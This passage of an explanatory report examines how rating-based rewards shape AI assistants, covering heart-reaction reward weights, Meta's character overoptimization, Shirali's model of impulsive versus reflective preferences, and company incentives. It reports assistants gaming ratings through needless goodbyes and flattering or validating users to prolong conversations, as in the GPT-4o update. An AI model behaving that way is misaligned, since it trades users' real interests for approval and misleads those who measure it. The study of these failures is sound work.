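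A developer can also limit the total weight of ratings in the reward. The heart-reaction experiment by Han and colleagues is the most direct test of this. Raising the weight on predicted hearts from 0 to 0.1 lowered helpfulness by about 0.4 percentage points for each point gained in hearts. From 0.1 to 0.3, the loss was about 0.7 points for each point gained, so the trade-off got worse as the weight rose. The needless goodbyes became obvious only at the higher weight.

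This supports a low weight but doesn't establish which weight is safe. A weight of 0.1 has more influence if the scores vary widely, or if another reward also favours cheerful replies. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. They expect this to permit a goodbye only at the natural end of a conversation, but they did not test it.

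Nie and colleagues restricted user signals more tightly. They tried five but used only two: whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. They used these predictions to select sample replies for the model to imitate, and relied mainly on annotators' preferences for the reward. This reduces but does not remove the influence of user signals, because a model that imitates highly rated replies still learns what earns high ratings.

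They also limited how far they optimized against the reward model. Before each release, they measured how often it scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's. For version 12, the figure was 70.7% on users' conversations but 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. In the live test, the share of people using the characters barely changed, and engagement among those users fell by 2.9%. High scores on users' conversations alongside lower engagement are what overoptimization would produce.

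Afterwards, the engineers aimed for 60% and treated 65% as a limit, and the next three versions increased engagement again. The limit may not fully explain the improvement, because they had also changed the annotation guidelines and training data to reduce version 12's heavy use of emojis. One failure is too little evidence to set an exact threshold for other assistants.

### When people's own answers conflict

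All five practices depend on people's answers being a better guide than their behaviour. But people's stated preferences can also conflict with each other. For example, someone may like a post but not think it is good for the world. In chat, a user might want reassurance tonight and wish next month that the assistant had been blunt.

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyses a related conflict mathematically. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, he divides the user into a reflective side, which decides whether to engage, and an impulsive side, which decides for how long. The algorithm optimizes for long engagement. A user can teach it her real interests by refusing tempting content, but she loses whatever enjoyment that content would have given her.

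Let r_b be the value to her of the content she really wants and r_a the value of the tempting content. If too few other users share her interests, refusing is worthwhile only if she plans far enough ahead:

number of interactions she must plan for > r_b / (r_b − r_a)

She has to look more than five interactions ahead if the two values are 10 and 8, and more than 20 ahead if they are 10 and 9.5. A less patient user chooses what tempts her, and the algorithm keeps offering it.

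Shirali then adds a button that takes a little effort to press and signals disinterest. Suppose pressing it takes 1 unit of effort and the user usually spends twice as long on the tempting content as on the content she wants. In the first example, the number of interactions then falls from 5 to 3.5. The button helps because she can signal disinterest without refusing the content entirely.

This theoretical result concerns a conflict between engagement and people's real interests. It does not show that survey answers are inconsistent and, if anything, supports giving people a deliberate way to object. But Shirali points out that the algorithm in his model could maximize human approval instead of engagement. If people press thumbs-up on impulse, an assistant trained on those ratings could have the same problem as a feed trained on clicks.

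Asking people the same question at different times and in different words would show where their answers conflict. Someone would still have to decide which answer to use, and that means deciding what the assistant is for.

### Whether a company would act on the answers

Platforms have generally given retention priority over survey results. Meta chose its question about returning because the answers predicted return visits, and Cunningham and colleagues recommend surveys partly because they may improve retention. Platform experience therefore offers much less evidence about what a company does when satisfaction and retention conflict than about what happens when they agree.

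Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms give substantial weight to quality measures, even when this lowers engagement in the short term. Their reasons include retention, ethical concerns, and pressure from advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press. An assistant's developer may have similar reasons, particularly if its customers are businesses that need correct answers.

The incentive depends on how the assistant makes money. A company that charges for each use gains from a long conversation, even if an engineer only wanted a quick answer. Shirali gives this example, along with a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating them when challenging them would help more. A company that charges a fixed subscription has less reason to prolong a conversation, but it still gains from whatever makes people renew.

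Meta's characters show how a company's goal can shape what it measures. Nie and colleagues say they aimed to increase engagement. They also made the characters better at following instructions and less prone to lecturing. But the main response measures they list do not include whether a character agrees with a user who is wrong. A random survey or a year-long holdout would measure this only if the company chose to include it.

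A company can also choose a question for the answer it is likely to produce. Workshop participants noted that a platform can experiment with wording until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change. The change may be good. For example, former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. The same technique could also justify a harmful change.

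A developer could make it harder to overrule a warning by publishing the test question, and the result that would stop a release, before the test begins. Outside researchers could then check whether it kept its commitment. Without such a commitment, a company can easily ignore the warning, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. The flattery in that update was conspicuous. If a change instead left people slightly worse off over a year while they kept paying, the company would have little commercial reason to reverse it, even if a survey detected the harm.
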